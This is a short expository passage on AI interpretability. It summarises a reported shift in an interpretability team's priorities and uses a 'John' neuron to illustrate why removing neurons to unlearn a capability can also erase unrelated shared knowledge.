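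Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to decompose models fully into interpretable components. The team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and into describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. This approach allows the choice of unit to vary with the question, though it doesn't settle which unit is right.

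The "John" neuron shows that a better choice of unit can't always separate abilities. Suppose a company wants its model to forget how to crack passwords, and removes a group of neurons that includes this one. The model would also lose some of its support for the name of the Gospel's author, because the two facts share an answer. Splitting the line width head might separate its jobs, but the "John" neuron has a single, clear output and no smaller part to remove, so the sharing is in the model itself.
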